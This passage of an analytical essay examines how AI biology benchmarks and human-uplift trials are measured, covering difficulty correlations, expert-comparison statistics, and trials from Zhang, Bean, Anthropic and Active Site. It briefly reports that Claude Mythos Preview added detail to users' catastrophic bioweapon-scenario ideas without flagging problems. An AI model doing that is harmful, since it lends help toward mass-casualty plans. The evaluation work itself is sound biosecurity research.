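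Deleting every question that works differently for different groups would be a mistake. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), an analysis of 42,180 school test questions, linked differential item functioning to particular words, many of which came from minor topics that the test's planners had included on purpose. A virology test that dropped all the questions on which models do unexpectedly badly would hide the models' weaknesses.

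### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

A common scale would be more plausible if people and models found the same questions hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using 21 models and four exams that many students had already taken. They ranked the questions by difficulty for students and again for models, then correlated the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

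| Exam | Questions | Correlation | Solved by over 90% of models | Same, for the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The medical correlation is low partly because the exam was too easy for the models. Nearly all of them solved three quarters of the questions, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The last two columns are more informative. In medicine, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest and, by subtraction, about 78% of the rest, so a question's difficulty for students made little difference. In SAT maths, the same calculation gives 32% and 66%. The contrast fits the idea that factual recall separates people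 and models more than reasoning does, although the exams also differ in other ways.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open models on 1,053 questions in reading, US history and economics. They partly avoided the problem of easy questions by recording how much probability a model gave to the right option, not just whether the model chose it. This probability correlated most strongly with the share of people who answered correctly on one level of an English reading test, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds the correlation was negative, so models tended to give the right option more probability on questions that children found harder. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. However, the models had to answer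 with a single letter, without working anything out, and some questions replaced a picture with a description.

Results in mathematics are similar. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers correlated at 0.34 with human ratings. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from thousands of models' results on six benchmarks and found that it was mostly weakly related to measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. These measures are poor substitutes for people's test results, though, since a question's grade depends on when schools teach the topic rather than on how many people get it wrong.

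Question difficulties can correlate only modestly even when all the test-takers are models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 maths questions in 11 languages and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. The average correlation between pairs of languages was only 0.50, with 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. If translation alone can change the order of difficulty that much, a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between people and models does not prove that their minds are radically different.

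Some studies have found closer agreement. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), 50 model respondents produced estimates similar to those from 50 undergraduates. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language, not across single questions. Averaging over a whole task removes much of the noise but also hides disagreements about individual questions.

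The largest improvement came from telling a model to make a student's mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 15 fraction problems that 536 schoolchildren had answered. When they asked the model to answer as a typical student would, the problems' difficulty for the model had a correlation of 0.24 with their difficulty for the children. The correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when they instead gave the model profiles listing which fraction skills a child had and hadn't mastered. This method is useful for developing school tests but not for comparing models with experts, because in that comparison the model should give the best answers it can.

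The people in these studies were mostly students, so the correlations for practising virologists could be higher or lower. The studies suggest that benchmark makers shouldn't assume a model will fail the questions that specialists fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. Benchmark makers also shouldn't ask a model to guess what people will find hard. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models do this for 1,031 Brazilian exam questions. The best models put the questions in roughly the right order but consistently underestimated their difficulty.

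### The question mix can decide the winner

When experts and models find different questions hard, the people who choose the questions can decide which group scores higher, often without meaning to. For example, experts might score 50% on recall questions and 70% on judgement questions, while a model scores 90% on recall and 40% on judgement.

| Share of recall questions | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
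| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 64% | 55% |

The model leads by 5 points when recall questions make up half the test, but the experts lead by 9 when they make up 30%, even though neither side's knowledge has changed. The two are level when recall makes up about 43% of the test, and the model leads at any larger share. A benchmark maker who finds recall questions easier to write and mark could easily exceed that share by accident.

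The chemistry results above are a real example of this. The chatbots outscored the students on 14 questions, averaging 90% to the students' 66%, but trailed them on the other eight, averaging 52% to 81%. If two of the 14 had had results like the other eight, the chatbots' overall lead would have disappeared.

Broad benchmarks often weight subjects unevenly in this way. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so in a plain average an extra percentage point in law raises the total nearly six times as much as one in chemistry. There is no reason to think law is six times as important to whatever MMLU measures.

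Reporting a separate score for each type of question solves most of this, because readers can then weight the types to suit their own purpose. If the benchmark's makers also want to give a single total, they should set the weights before seeing any results and base them on the relevant work, for example on how often a laboratory's problems need judgement rather than just knowledge of a fact.

### Is a shared ability necessary?

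Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions on a defined group of people, such as English-speaking adults, and a model doesn't belong to that group. The model may not even have the trait. They compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

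They also complain that many comparisons were almost bound to produce the results they did. Personality questionnaires often include statements and their opposites, so a model that gives the same answer every time gets a middling score and looks like an average person. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. This evidence concerns personality questionnaires, which have no correct answers. A model that consistently picks the correct one of four options on a virology test must have some information about the answers.

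Their argument about whether results carry over to new questions matters more for technical tests. When researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models usually kept their ranking even when their scores changed a lot. Sühr and colleagues add that this stability holds only among models trained on the same data. People and language models haven't learned from the same material, so a model that beats specialists on one set of tasks may lose to them on a related set.

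One could reply that a test of useful answers needs only relevant tasks, not a shared trait. For example, a pottery supplier could take 200 questions from its customers, get an answer to each from its resident potter and from a model, and try out the advice. If the potter's advice fixed 50% of the problems and the model's fixed 70%, the model would be the better source of advice for these customers, however it produces its answers. The supplier would have counted successes on a sample of tasks without measuring anyone's "pottery ability".

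This reply seems right to me, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Sühr and colleagues leave room for it, since they accept that comparing models with people can teach us what models can do. The supplier has learned nothing about whether the model could run a kiln, and the result may not hold if next year's customers ask about different problems. Anyone who extends the result to other skills is again assuming a shared ability and needs evidence for it.

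Even the narrow conclusion requires the questions to resemble those people would ask in practice. The unsearchable questions in the Virology Capabilities Test make sense for a hard test, but they are probably not typical of what someone with a failed experiment would ask. The result is best read as showing that the model outperformed experts on obscure troubleshooting questions. Its lead on everyday ones could be larger or smaller.

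### Calculating the gap

The model and the experts should answer the same questions. For each question, the testers subtract the share of experts who were right from the share of the model's runs that were right. The gap between the model and the experts is the average of these differences. If some experts skipped a question, only those who answered it are counted, so the comparison still uses the same questions for both.

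Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers on its score. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 questions, its score will typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, but the average of 20 runs will vary by only about 1 point. Extra runs don't show how the model would have done on other questions, and they still come from one model rather than a group of models. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't settled whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. For a claim about one named model, treating the model as an individual with somewhat variable answers seems the natural choice.

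The choice of questions causes more uncertainty. Suppose that scores on individual questions vary with a standard deviation of 40 points on each side, and the test has 100 questions. The standard error of the gap is then

√(2 × 40² × (1 − r)/100),

where *r* is the correlation between the experts' and the model's results across questions. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error is 4.0 points. If it is 0.13, as in the medical exam, the standard error is 5.3 points. Giving both sides the same questions therefore adds less precision when they find different questions hard.

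The experts are a sample too. If there are 20 of them and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of people adds a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 points. The combined standard error from both sources is roughly 5.7 points, so a lead of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. A test with 1,000 questions would cut the combined error to about 2.8 points, and most of what remained would come from having only 20 experts. Testers can estimate these errors by computer, drawing new sets of questions and experts at random from the originals thousands of times and measuring how much the gap changes.

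### What "beats 94% of experts" means

The virologists answered different questions depending on their sub-areas, and some sub-areas have harder questions than others. To say that o3 beats a particular virologist, the testers therefore have to compare her score with o3's score on the same questions. In an invented pottery test, glaze specialists score 55% on glaze questions and kiln specialists score 20% on kiln questions. The model scores 60% and 30%, so it beats both groups on their own questions. But if the testers use its overall average of 45%, it appears to lose to the glaze specialists.

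Each expert's own score may also be very imprecise. If someone answers *n* questions with a chance *p* of being right on each, the standard error of their score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 22% on 20 questions, this is about 9 percentage points, so the expert's true accuracy could plausibly be from 4% to 40%.

That imprecision affects the percentage of experts a model beats. Suppose all the experts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 22%, and the model's true accuracy is 45%. The model is better than every one of them, but some will beat it by luck. Counting a tie as half a win, the model would beat

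- about 78% of them if each answered 5 questions;
- about 94% if each answered 20;
- over 99.9% if each answered 100.

So "beats 94% of experts" needn't mean that 6% of virologists know more than the model, and in this example none do. The percentage also depends on how many questions each expert answered, which makes it hard to compare between tests. Luck on short tests tends to lower a high percentage, so it is unlikely to have created o3's lead and may have hidden some of it.

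Item response theory can be used to compare people who answered different questions, because it estimates each question's difficulty along with each person's ability. But as Säuberli and colleagues note, it generally needs larger samples than simpler methods, and few benchmark developers can recruit hundreds of virologists. Placing a model on this scale would also require the questions to work the same way for people and models.

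The percentage of experts a model beats has its own margin of error. If a model beats 47 of 50 experts (94%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The interval would be wider if many of the experts answered the same questions, because one unusual question could then change several results. The average gap in points, with its margin of error, is a better main result to report because it shows how far ahead the model is. A model could beat 94% of experts by only one question each, and the percentage would not show how small that lead was.

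## Does a high-scoring model make its users better at written tasks?

A model that knows more than virologists adds to danger mainly through the people who use it. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI model, compared with people who have only other resources, such as a search engine. Studying it properly takes three scores: the model's alone, people's alone, and people's with the model. Then

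uplift = people with the model − people alone,

loss = model alone − people with the model.

A benchmark measures only how well the model performs by itself. Suppose a model scores 80% on a pottery test and apprentices working alone score 20%. If the apprentices copy every answer from the model, the uplift is the full 60 points. If they describe their problems badly or distrust the replies, the uplift could be close to zero. They could also score above 80% by catching some of the model's mistakes, or below 20% if bad advice makes them abandon correct answers.

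### Novices on biology tests

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology took the written tests over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. A second group of 47 people had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long computer-based task, with or without AI, and the longest had a 13-hour limit. Participants with AI could ask several models the same question, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those without AI could use the rest of the internet.

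Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. After a statistical adjustment, overall accuracy was over 17% for novices with AI and about 5% for those without, a ratio of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when right answers are rare, but the gap between them grows as accuracy rises.

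| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

For a baseline accuracy of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, so the uplift is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. They got credit for a question only if they judged all four or five of its statements correctly, so 5.1% is about what random guessing would earn, even though the novices without AI had a search engine and plenty of time. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

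The study has several weaknesses. Only ten people produced the written answers, too few to represent novices in general, even though each worked under both conditions. Some participants across the two groups had tested language models or written prompts before, which may have made them better users than most. Blinding was impossible because participants knew whether they had a chatbot. Participants could stop when they felt they were making no progress, so those without AI may have given up sooner. The questions that a few of them found online could have helped either group. These problems are unlikely to account for a fivefold difference on the virology test, but they make it risky to apply the 17% to other novices.

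### Better than experts, worse than the models

Novices with AI outscored experts on three tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% to 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% to 31.0%). But the experts had less time, and the study had no group of experts with AI, so we don't know whether a novice with these models would score close to a virologist with the same models.

The fourth test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers basic laboratory techniques and produced a different ranking. Models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. The novices scored below the experts even though they could consult such models. The fact that a model outscores experts therefore doesn't establish that its users will.

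Models alone also outscored the assisted novices on LAB-Bench, 60.5% to 42.2%. The assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the novices answered only 18 questions from this exam, so their lead is about one question.

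The novices probably lost points partly because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Most of them (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, but novices have little knowledge to check answers against. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In this study, greater deference to the models was associated with better scores.

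Refusals seem to explain less of the loss, since 89.6% of participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The safeguards may still have affected some of these participants' answers.

Long-Form Virology, a 13-hour design problem, was the exception to the general pattern of uplift. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. Participants only had to interpret it, whereas on other tasks a model could also find the right source for them.

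This explanation is reasonable but untested. Only about 15 people did the task, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The models also had to find the literature themselves, which may have led to advice that didn't match the paper in front of the participant. Repeating the task both with and without the paper supplied to the models would test the explanation. Future studies could also test whether uplift generally shrinks on long tasks, because real projects are more like a 13-hour problem than a multiple-choice question.

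The models' average on this task is a poor guide to what they could do, because two of the four refused most or all of the questions and got zero for each refusal. The instructions given to people also left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria on the final part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of novices, but it makes the comparison with models unreliable.

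### Medical advice for the public

A much larger trial in medicine found that far more of the model's performance was lost when people used it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant to each scenario. Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice.

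The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were about as good as the control group at choosing a response but worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the people using AI named a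 relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

The conversations show where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, averaging 26 points, occurred before the models gave their advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant details. The second loss was larger. Models mentioned a relevant condition in more than two thirds of conversations on average, but only about a third of users included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct,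 so they were hardly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This rewards longer lists, and a model may well list more conditions than a person does. The rule can't easily explain why results were also worse for choosing a response when a user was involved, since that question had a single right answer.

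Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the result. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did best on different scenarios. So neither the exam questions nor the simulation was an adequate substitute for testing the models with people.

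The trial took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much better. They may ask more useful questions or explain their advice more clearly, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do. The participants were also paid £2.25 to read about invented symptoms, and someone who is really ill might persist longer.

One likely reason AI helped novices in biology but not members of the public in medicine is that the biology questions were already written out. A novice could give the model everything it needed, whereas the medical participants had to decide which details to pass on. People also know something about common illnesses and can look them up on a good website, while the biology novices started with almost no knowledge of the subject. The biology study also used newer models and allowed far more time. Someone with a failed experiment is in some ways more like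 the medical participants, because nobody has written the problem down for them and they may not know which details matter.

Professionally trained users don't necessarily benefit either. *Exploring patient trust* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with either a language model or conventional resources.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the model did well alone, but access to it didn't significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

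### Trained biologists and chemists

Developers have run some trials with trained scientists, but few publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. The groups in that trial had just 8 to 10 people.

Anthropic has since published larger trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

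| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. But every protocol had at least one critical failure, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two. The size of the uplift therefore depends on the measure of success, because the model made the protocols a good deal better but didn't increase the number that could work as written.

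The biologists and the model working alone did about equally well. The groups were too small for the difference between 4.3 and 4.0 to mean much. There is no sign of the heavy losses seen in the medical trial, or that the biologists' training let them correct many of the model's critical mistakes.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and noticed that the model sometimes added detail to users' unworkable ideas without flagging problems. All ten biologists used the model, so the trial had no comparison group and can't measure uplift directly.

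Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could make up for missing specialist knowledge. It paired six PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

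Six teams are too few to show this. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. No team worked without the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured the actual time.

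When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The two exercises suggest that generalists with a strong model can come close to specialists on a written plan, but they don't show which group is better.

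These small studies strongly influence conclusions about risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to replace rare specialists depends mostly on weaknesses people found when they tried to get dangerous help from it.

### What could more skilled users gain?

Users can become more skilled at working with models, or they can learn more about the subject. A simple formula separates the two. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *h* the share of its right answers that the user keeps, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects. Then

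accuracy with the model = mh + (1 − m)c.

Someone who copies every model answer has *h* = 1 and *c* = 0, and scores exactly *m*. On the molecular biology test, models scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. If the models answered as well for the novices as they did when tested alone, the novices kept at most about half of the models' right answers, and copying every answer would have nearly doubled their score. Measured uplift can therefore grow without any new model, as people learn when to trust existing models.

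However, users who simply defer to the model can't score higher than it does. To do better they have to correct it, which depends more on knowledge of the subject. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, specialists spotted a trade-off between disease-resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. In a chemistry trial, Mythos 5 also helped users with more expertise more, though only seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

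Experts may miss some errors too. Some who tested Mythos Preview felt it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. A user's impression of being helped is therefore weak evidence of uplift, especially if the user is a novice.

Correcting a model becomes riskier as the model improves. Suppose a user keeps 90% of a model's right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 50% of the time, the user scores 55%, which is better than the model alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same user scores 83% and would do better to copy its answers. On a long protocol, though, copying keeps every critical error the model makes, and one is enough to ruin the work.

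These studies would benefit most from adding a group of experts with AI, working on the same tasks and under the same time limits as the novices. Researchers could also train some novices to use the models before the test. If trained novices reached the model's own score, much of the loss that Zhang and colleagues measured would be temporary. People who already have expert training would be the most capable users if experts with AI scored well above the model.

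## Do test scores predict success in a laboratory?

A good written answer doesn't guarantee good laboratory work. Every virology protocol in Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview contained at least one critical failure, and even with a flawless protocol, somebody still has to carry it out.

Carrying out an experiment takes dexterity, because many procedures involve moving tiny volumes of liquid accurately and keeping samples sterile. It also takes familiarity with the laboratory's machines, which may differ from those in the instructions. A laboratory worker has to notice when something has gone wrong, sometimes only from a slight change in how a sample looks. She also has to persist for weeks, since a mistake may not show until days later, when she has to start again.

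Written questions usually identify the problem, so they don't test whether the test-taker would have noticed it. A potter asked about a glaze with pinholes learns from the question that there is a fault and what it looks like. An apprentice at the kiln might not see the pinholes, or might think that glaze always looks like that. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a similar problem with laboratory data. Existing benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday experiments fail, produce ambiguous images and give conflicting results. In November 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 routine tasks on raw data to address this. But interpreting data is only part of laboratory work, and to find out whether AI helps people do experiments, researchers need to observe people doing them.

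### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public experiment of this kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field.

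Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. A computer program then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Blocked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Neither group could ask anyone for help by email, chat or online forum.

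The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

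The participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples didn't. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups. The team registered its main outcome, completion of the whole core sequence, before the trial began. It lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

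| Task | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.8 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.7 |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.3 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.6 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures unless they had already succeeded.

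### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the group without AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account of the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

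The main outcome required the same person to succeed at all three core tasks, which made it especially sensitive to luck. Virus production was one of the hardest tasks, and 14 people in the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 9 in the internet group. But only 4 of those 14 also completed the other two tasks, compared with 5 of the 9, so the AI group finished behind on the main outcome.

The table shows how often a trial of this size would have at least five completions without AI and at most four with it, under three assumptions about novices' true chances.

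| True chance without AI | True chance with AI | How often this would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 24% |
| 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 4% | 8% | 5% |

The result therefore fits best with AI making no difference, but it also fits reasonably well with AI making completion 1.4 times as likely. A doubling fits less well but is still possible. Hong and colleagues' own confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could also have made novices much less likely to succeed.

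The team had expected many more people to finish. It chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% would with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Settling the matter with this outcome would take a much larger trial. If 6% of novices finish without AI, a trial needs roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase with a one-sided test. For a task like cell culture, where 55% succeed without AI, 55 people in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional increase. Tasks that about half the participants can do are therefore far more informative, even if they resemble the feared outcome less closely.

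Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four people with five.

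### Progress short of completion

Someone who nearly finishes a task and someone who never starts it both count as failures. To distinguish these cases, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. For every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached it. That is 21 of the 22 steps, though Active Site's own account gives the figure as 16 of 17.

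This is weaker evidence than winning 21 out of 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a few extra people starting a task can give their group a lead at several steps in a row. Hong and colleagues therefore also modelled the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

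Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days), and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. Some caution is needed because the team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one of the four would look as favourable as cell culture did in the full comparison.

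Whether more time would have turned this progress into completions depends on where people were stuck. An AI user who had grown healthy cells but run out of time might well have finished later. In molecular cloning, however, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Extra weeks would help those who had requested the wrong materials only if they eventually discovered their mistake.

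### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% completion without AI and 27% with it.

The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The virologists badly overestimated novices even without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the others could be partly chance.

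The virologists' forecasts implied that AI would make completion about 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate, but their forecast for the AI group was the least accurate of all. Someone reading a benchmark can likewise be roughly right about how much AI helps and still badly misjudge how many people could do the work with it, because they are wrong about how many could do it without AI.

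Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

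### Other users and other laboratories

The result of a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory looks more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The task took about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

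On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff helped anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap by letting people finish who would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the trial was too small for a statistical conclusion.

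The study's observations are more useful than its totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This kind of error is hard to find with a written test because the test doesn't involve the actual equipment. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but volunteers then complained that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down.

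AI can contribute more when skilled people do the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine method for copying DNA in a harmless test system. Over several rounds, GPT-5 proposed variations, scientists at the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the results went back to GPT-5 before the next round. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA, and the scientists confirmed this in repeated experiments.

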